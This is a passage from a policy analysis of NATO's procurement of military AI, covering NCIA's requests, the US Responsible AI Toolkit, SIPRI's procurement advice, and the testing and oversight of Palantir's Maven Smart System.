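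The omission matters less in NCIA's *ISR Collection Orchestration Service* (2026), a request dated 1 April for a single platform through which NATO staff could order satellite images and other surveillance data. AI is a small part of it. NCIA wanted the contractor to be able to hire other companies to supply advanced AI, which could leave the agency without a direct contract with whoever built a model. The request's rules on service failures are a good example of a testable requirement. They set deadlines for five levels of incident, and the contractor must restore service within one hour for the most serious. NCIA could write requirements for missed detections or false alerts in much the same way.

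Both documents are early market research, so NCIA may add the principles when it writes a tender. But the agency planned no further discussions with industry after either request, so it passed up an easy chance to learn what evidence companies could supply and what that evidence would cost.

### The American toolkit and NATO's version

Drafters can start with the Responsible AI Toolkit, an online set of questions for teams that build or buy AI, which the US Department of Defense published in November 2023. The department's guide to the toolkit, *What is Responsible AI (RAI)?*, describes a process in which the team first writes down the project's risks as short "statements of concern". The team then chooses how to measure those risks, works to reduce them, evaluates the results, keeps records and monitors the system in use. Some questions are gates, which the team should resolve before moving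 to the next stage.

As an example of governability, the guide recommends that an object-detection project use software that estimates how uncertain the model is or recognises inputs unlike its training data. For the vehicle tool, this software might warn an analyst that the tool is unreliable on a snowy image. The department acknowledges that such software covers only part of the principle.

The toolkit also prompts buyers to ask about documentation, usage rights and access to data. Another question, in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, is whether all requirements have "appropriate modes of assessment, and benchmarks of success and failure". NCIA's draft for the agentic platform has such a benchmark for availability but not for alert quality. The toolkit would help a drafter notice this gap, but it would not supply the missing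 benchmark because it leaves most thresholds to each project.

The toolkit is voluntary, and a recent survey suggests that a voluntary tool can guarantee little. In the summer of 2025, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), four said none of their project's requirements matched the department's responsible AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs. GAO warned that ten cases cannot represent the whole department, and the survey did not test the toolkit.

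The American version is still online, as is a version for generative AI that the U.S. Department of Defense launched in December 2024. The CDAO, the Pentagon office in charge of AI, still describes the toolkit as a "minimum viable product" that it will keep updating. The department now calls it the "Reliable" AI toolkit on its home page, though other pages still use "Responsible".

The policy behind it has changed more. The Pentagon's strategy of January 2026 does not mention ethical use, as Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) reported. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) explains that the strategy redefined responsible AI as using models free from usage policies that may limit lawful military applications. The responsible AI division had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to Oliverio's *Pentagon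 AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The promised updates may therefore come slowly.

The version that the Pentagon adapted with NATO is harder to assess. According to Breaking Defense, Matthew Johnson, then the Pentagon's director of responsible AI, said in October 2024 that his team had mapped it to NATO's principles and data life cycle. This took some new work because NATO treats lawfulness as a separate principle and the Pentagon does not. Johnson hoped that similar processes would let one country accept another's certification without repeating all the tests. That could save time, but a buyer who needs a system to work in snow would still learn little from a certificate based on desert images.

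NATO does not appear to have published its version of the toolkit since then. NATO intended such toolkits for its own bodies and any member that wanted them, according to the review board's founding text, so NCIA's staff may well have access to NATO's version. A company preparing a bid can read only the American version and has to guess where NATO's questions differ.

### Who could run the tests

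NATO's 2021 strategy foresaw one or more AI test centres that would develop best practices for its members. DIANA has the main network of test centres today, and it is still growing. In June 2026, DIANA's board approved a 2027 budget that includes five new centres in Romania (Dumitrescu, 2026, *Romania strengthens position in NATO’s innovation network*). Nordic Defence Sector's *VTT och Millog fördjupar samarbetet inom NATO DIANA* (2026) describes what companies can get from a test centre in Finland, where the defence firm Millog is contributing sites for evaluating new technology against defence requirements. On 29 October, NATO (2026) announced that DIANA and Ukraine had agreed to develop and test technologies together.

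These centres mainly help innovators improve their products, which is a different job from deciding whether NCIA should accept a delivery. It is also unclear how many of them can test AI against the principles. A centre with suitable images could run the vehicle test for NCIA, provided NCIA supplied the thresholds and withheld the images from the supplier.

NCIA could also do much of the work itself. Between 2018 and January 2025, a team of 20 NCIA data scientists and engineers delivered 15 AI projects to 11 NATO bodies. With that experience, the team could probably test a vehicle detector. When NCIA has built the tool itself, however, someone outside the project should run the acceptance test.

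## What outsiders can establish about NCIA's practice

*Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin 2026), a study of how states buy military AI, offers a useful standard for judging NCIA. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) published it in February 2026, and the Canadian and Dutch defence ministries funded the work. The study draws on public statements, policy documents, research literature, a closed workshop, and interviews with procurement officials and other experts.

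The study is a limited guide to NCIA. Readers cannot check what people said in a closed workshop, and the three case studies (Ukraine, the United States and the United Kingdom) are not meant to be typical. Goussac and Boulanin studied states and left the role of international institutions to later research. They also excluded AI for support work such as logistics and personnel management, so their advice fits NCIA's command software better than its office tools.

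NCIA is not unusual in being hard to assess. Researchers found that how states carry out their commitments to responsible AI in faster procurement "remains difficult to establish". Ukraine reportedly puts products through a legal and ethical review before offering them to military units on its online marketplace, Brave1, but few details of the review are public. British policy on faster procurement does not explain how the defence ministry applies its commitment to responsible AI in the process.

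The British Ministry of Defence has published more than NATO about its method. It has a public directive on dependable AI, and each of its main branches has named a senior officer for responsible AI. In November 2025 it launched a pilot platform that tests AI models for performance, reliability, robustness and security. This shows that a defence organisation can say who is responsible and what it tests for without releasing the test results.

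### NCIA's documents against SIPRI's advice

Goussac and Boulanin say that explicitly mentioning responsible AI commitments in procurement rules is an important first step. NCIA took this step in July 2026 by naming NATO's principles in its bidding instructions, but that clause mainly concerns the supplier's own use of AI. The AI subset of the general terms may refer to the principles in relation to the products NCIA buys.

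SIPRI also advises writing explicit, testable requirements before issuing a tender, because safeguards are hard to add later. NCIA follows this advice less closely. Its requests for a missile-defence framework and an alert service set no standard for the quality of the framework or the alerts, though it may add standards in later tenders.

Goussac and Boulanin also want buyers to publish what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds, documentation and testing protocols. NCIA's known requests and bidding instructions don't specify how many errors the agency will accept or how it will test for them. There is good reason to keep such numbers in a restricted tender package, since an enemy who knew that a detector missed a fifth of vehicles in snow would know when to move. That reason hardly applies to a list of the records a supplier must keep. A company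 training a model today needs that list before the tender arrives, because it may be unable to work out later where its data came from.

### How NCIA bought Maven

The purchase outsiders know most about is the Maven Smart System NATO. The software combines data from satellites, radars and many separate databases into one picture for commanders, and adds AI tools, including language models. NCIA and Palantir completed the deal on 25 March 2025. According to NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), it took six months from outlining the requirement to acquiring the system, and Allied Command Operations was expected to start using it within 30 days.

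NATO bought Palantir's Maven without a competition. A representative of SHAPE, the headquarters of Allied Command Operations, told the defence publisher Janes that the allies had agreed to buy from a single source, as Rozouvan reported in *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven*. The representative added that Maven was already "active and proven" across nine NATO nations. Admiral Pierre Vandier, the head of Allied Command Transformation, later gave a similar reason in an interview. According to the summary in The European Conservative's *Europe Has No Rival to Palantir’s War AI, NATO Says*, he described Maven as an off-the-shelf solution and said that Europe had no viable alternative.

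These are plausible grounds for choosing Palantir. Use by nine countries is decent evidence that the software works in the field, though it doesn't show how often the AI is wrong or whether officers understand its output. Because NCIA bought from a single source, outsiders also had no rival bids to compare and no losing bidder's complaint to learn from. The AI clause in the bidding instructions came more than a year too late to apply, so outsiders don't know what duties Palantir accepted on logging, testing or model updates.

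The price is also uncertain. Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir's Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* noted that the contract's value was not disclosed. A news digest, Fox and Lion's *Palantir Says NATO Maven AI Has No Kill Switch After Starlink* (2026), puts it at €480 million, but the digest may have confused this contract with a separate $480 million Maven contract that the US Army awarded Palantir in 2024.

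In its announcement, NCIA promised that commanders could use AI "safely and securely" and listed targeting among the uses. It did not mention the six principles, even though targeting is where lawfulness and human responsibility matter most.

### What is public about testing

An official at Allied Command Transformation told Janes in April 2025 that NATO would demonstrate Maven at that year's Coalition Warrior Interoperability Exercise, where allies check whether their systems work together. For technical reasons, NATO would not officially test it there alongside other systems. Maven was due to enter use in May, so its first users could not rely on results from that exercise.

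In August 2025 the Joint Warfare Centre, which runs NATO exercises from Stavanger in Norway, trained some of its staff on the software (Joint Warfare Centre, 2025). Maven reached "full technical operational capability" on 22 June 2026, and four days later NCIA wrote to SHAPE that the system met all of Allied Command Operations' requirements. The Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026), which reproduces SHAPE's account, reports that Maven was "tested extensively" over the previous year.

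NCIA's letter is the strongest public evidence that Maven met its requirements, but SHAPE's account does not list them, so it is unclear how much the letter shows about the principles. Meeting them all would be impressive if they included error rates and complete records of AI outputs, but would reveal little about responsible use if they mostly concerned the number of connected systems and headquarters. The one exercise described in any detail, Steadfast Deterrence 2026, used Maven to automate scripting and the responses of the opposing force. That tests whether the software helps to run an exercise, not whether it identifies targets correctly.

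NATO's Security Accreditation Board also cleared Maven to run on the alliance's classified network. Colonel Arnel David of the US Army, who directs Task Force Maven, the SHAPE team introducing the system, described this as authority to use it "for everything, including exercises, missions, and activities". This kind of accreditation covers the protection of information and networks. It supports the security part of the reliability principle, but a secure system can still misidentify a civilian lorry as a military one.

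The system also keeps changing. Maven can run models from different companies, including Mistral AI and Meta, and its users can build their own applications on it. AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director*, a conference report from June 2026, reported just under 50 new applications. David expected hundreds of people to be building more by the end of the year. Each new application may create another use case for NATO to define and test, since a test completed in June cannot cover an application that an officer writes in December. Neither SHAPE's account nor David's speech explains who checks such applications before other people rely on them.

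In SIGNAL Media's *NATO's 'Digital Lethality Branch' Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*, Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, the task force's chief of AI, said that a country can tag an image as "not for targeting" and the software will keep it out of the targeting workflow. This would be easy to test by tagging some images and checking whether any get through. David said that NATO controls all software updates, which would let it retest each one before use. Both claims come from the people running the programme, so they are better evidence of how Maven is designed than of how well it performs.

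Lubecke also said, less reassuringly, that machines must pass data straight to one another and that "the human can only get involved when they have to". He was talking about reducing delays on the battlefield, and he added that people should keep some agency to change the outcome of a fight. But the principle of responsibility requires "appropriate levels of judgment and care", so a reviewer would want to know which steps need a person's approval.

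### How to read the silence

NATO would probably keep detailed test results secret whether they were good or bad, so their absence is weak evidence of anything. The usual justification for such secrecy is the need to protect capabilities. Tuinman (2025), then a junior Dutch defence minister, gave that reason for refusing to tell parliament which military units used Palantir's software.

That reasoning is much less persuasive when applied to the bare fact that an assessment took place. NATO promised in 2021 to assess risks or impacts before deploying AI. A sentence confirming this for Maven would give an enemy nothing useful, yet neither NCIA's announcement of the purchase nor SHAPE's announcement of full capability includes one. This is some reason to suspect that the principles were not prominent in the programme, but it is far from proof that nobody applied them, because press releases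 are short and leave out a great deal.

Information can also be missing because nobody has compiled it. The Dutch government, for example, told parliament that it had no overview of its current, planned and expired contracts with Palantir because each public body handles its own purchases.

People with access to the files could settle much of this without revealing secrets. The International Board of Auditors for NATO, the alliance's external auditor, examines the performance of NATO bodies as well as their accounts. It could check whether the Maven contract contains AI terms and whether anyone completed a self-assessment, much as American auditors asked about requirements in ten Pentagon projects. The NATO Parliamentary Assembly, made up of legislators from member countries, can ask questions and publish reports, but it cannot compel NATO to hand over documents. National parliaments have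 more leverage over their own governments, which approve NATO's purchases.

### Objections to dependence and objections about the principles

Maven has spread quickly. By David's count, it has more than 10,000 users in NATO, and Startmag's *NATO embraces Palantir to monitor Russia* describes its use at Mons to watch the alliance's eastern flank. Poland signed its own contract with Palantir for Maven, as Adamowski reported in *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (2026). Other allies have avoided it, mostly because they don't want to depend on an American company.

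These worries grew in October 2026, after Ukraine reported new restrictions on its use of Starshield, SpaceX's military satellite service. Gray (2026) reported in *Palantir says it cannot shut off NATO AI system* that Germany and France had not adopted Maven for their own forces. The head of Germany's cyber command had called it "inconceivable" for a private company's employees to have access to the national military database. Louis Mosley, a Palantir executive, replied that customers decide whether Palantir staff are involved, and that neither Palantir nor the US government can switch the software off.

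France has developed Arcadia, an alternative to Palantir's software. Ruitenberg (2026) reported in *France to test its own AI-powered battlefield command in June NATO exercise* that France planned to test it alongside allies. According to Euronews (2026), Denmark is also looking for local alternatives, and Switzerland, which is not in NATO, has rejected Palantir's bids at least nine times over security concerns.

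A European supplier would reduce the dependence but would not by itself bring NATO closer to the six principles. A French or German system trained on too few winter images would fail in snow just as an American one would. Dependence can still conflict with the principles, since a command system that its supplier could withdraw in a crisis would hardly be reliable. Governability, however, requires that NATO's own operators can stop the software when it behaves in unintended ways. Mosley's denial of a foreign "kill switch" does not establish whether they can. His statement that customers have full operational control suggests that they can, but he was speaking for the company that sells the software.

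The Dutch debate contains both kinds of objection. Six Dijkstra (2025), in *Motie van het lid Six Dijkstra c.s.*, complained that the police and armed forces were using Palantir's software to process personal data about large groups of Dutch people while Dutch regulators had no access to the source code. A later answer from the Dutch government confirms that parliament adopted the motion, which called for independence from Palantir. The complaint about source code concerns accountability and traceability, though it was not aimed at NATO's Maven. A regulator would also learn fairly little about a trained model from source code alone, and logs and test results would be more useful.

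The motions of 2026 were more about dependence. In May, Dassen asked the government to move to European alternatives, partly because shared systems would help European forces work together (*Motie van het lid Dassen*, 2026). In a second motion on 2 July, Dassen mentioned NATO's use of Maven and asked the government to end all use of Palantir within two years.

The defence ministry had already chosen a slower course, which was to invest in a European system and keep using Palantir's until the new one was fully operational. The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Tweesporenbeleid ‘AI-Decision Support System’* (2026) lists three safeguards that are supposed to make this interim use responsible. Only security-screened staff with Dutch nationality may work with the software, all data stays under Dutch control in a private cloud, and access is limited to metadata. These are sensible protections against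 spying and foreign control, but none would detect a wrong label or make an officer check one, so "responsible" has a narrower meaning here than in NATO's principles. The Dutch government has since been in contact with France and others about developing a European system together. If they go ahead, they could write the principles into its specification from the start, as SIPRI advises.

The clearest public objection relevant to the principles is about speed. Jessica Dorsey, a Dutch university lecturer, called Maven's pace worrying because the attacks on Iran hit 5,000 targets in 96 hours, according to Kort.news' *NAVO omarmt omstreden AI-systeem van Palantir* (2026), a summary of a report by the broadcaster NOS. The US military used Maven on a large scale in those attacks. That is about 52 targets an hour, which raises the question of how carefully anyone could have examined each one.

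The figure is not enough to answer that question. If a team needed an hour for each target, 52 teams working around the clock could have kept up, and planners may have chosen many of the targets long before. The operation was also American, so it shows what the software makes possible, not how NATO uses it. Better evidence would be the time reviewers spent on each proposed target and the share they rejected. NATO could collect both in its exercises, and a rejection rate close to zero would be a warning sign.

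Some critics object to Palantir itself, including to its work for Israel and for the US immigration agency ICE. NATO's principles apply to AI applications and do not cover a supplier's work for other customers, so these objections raise a separate political question.

David has blamed much of the criticism on a misinformation campaign. He points out that NATO owns its data and keeps Maven on its own servers. This is a reasonable reply to fears about who controls the system, but it does not address Dorsey's point.

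### Fast purchase and slow assurance

Supporters of fast buying have a good argument that delay can make a system worse, because software usually takes years to buy, certify and deploy, and is typically out of date by then. An analyst named Sylvia called a six-month purchase "insane by defence standards" in *Nato acquires AI military system from Palantir* (2025), a comment from RUSI, the London defence think tank. Lubecke adds that some of the world's most combat-experienced soldiers serve in hostile countries, and that a gap in capability could lead an adversary to miscalculate. In Wavell Room (2025), a British military journal, members of Task Force Maven described themselves as part of a "digital insurgency" for faster adoption. Their enthusiasm probably helped to get the system working, but it is also a reason for somebody else to judge whether the system meets the principles.

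NATO bought Maven quickly, but almost 15 months passed between the deal and full capability, which left plenty of time for serious testing. However, NATO's bargaining position was strongest before it signed. After that, its ability to demand changes depended on the contract, and acting on a bad test result would have been awkward once headquarters relied on the software.

NATO could reduce this problem by approving uses in stages. It already did something similar for Maven's security, granting an initial authority to operate in under six months and full accreditation later. For the AI functions, it could allow searches of supply data early on and withhold target suggestions until they pass their own tests. Goussac and Boulanin think buying software in small steps can clarify responsibility if someone is accountable at each decision. NATO may have introduced Maven's functions in stages like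 these, but its public accounts do not describe any.

The pressure to buy quickly is still growing. On 5 November 2026, NATO launched a marketplace for buying counter-drone technology faster (NATO, 2026). A marketplace can make assurance easier if its operator tests each product before listing it and again after updates, because many buyers can then rely on the same tests.
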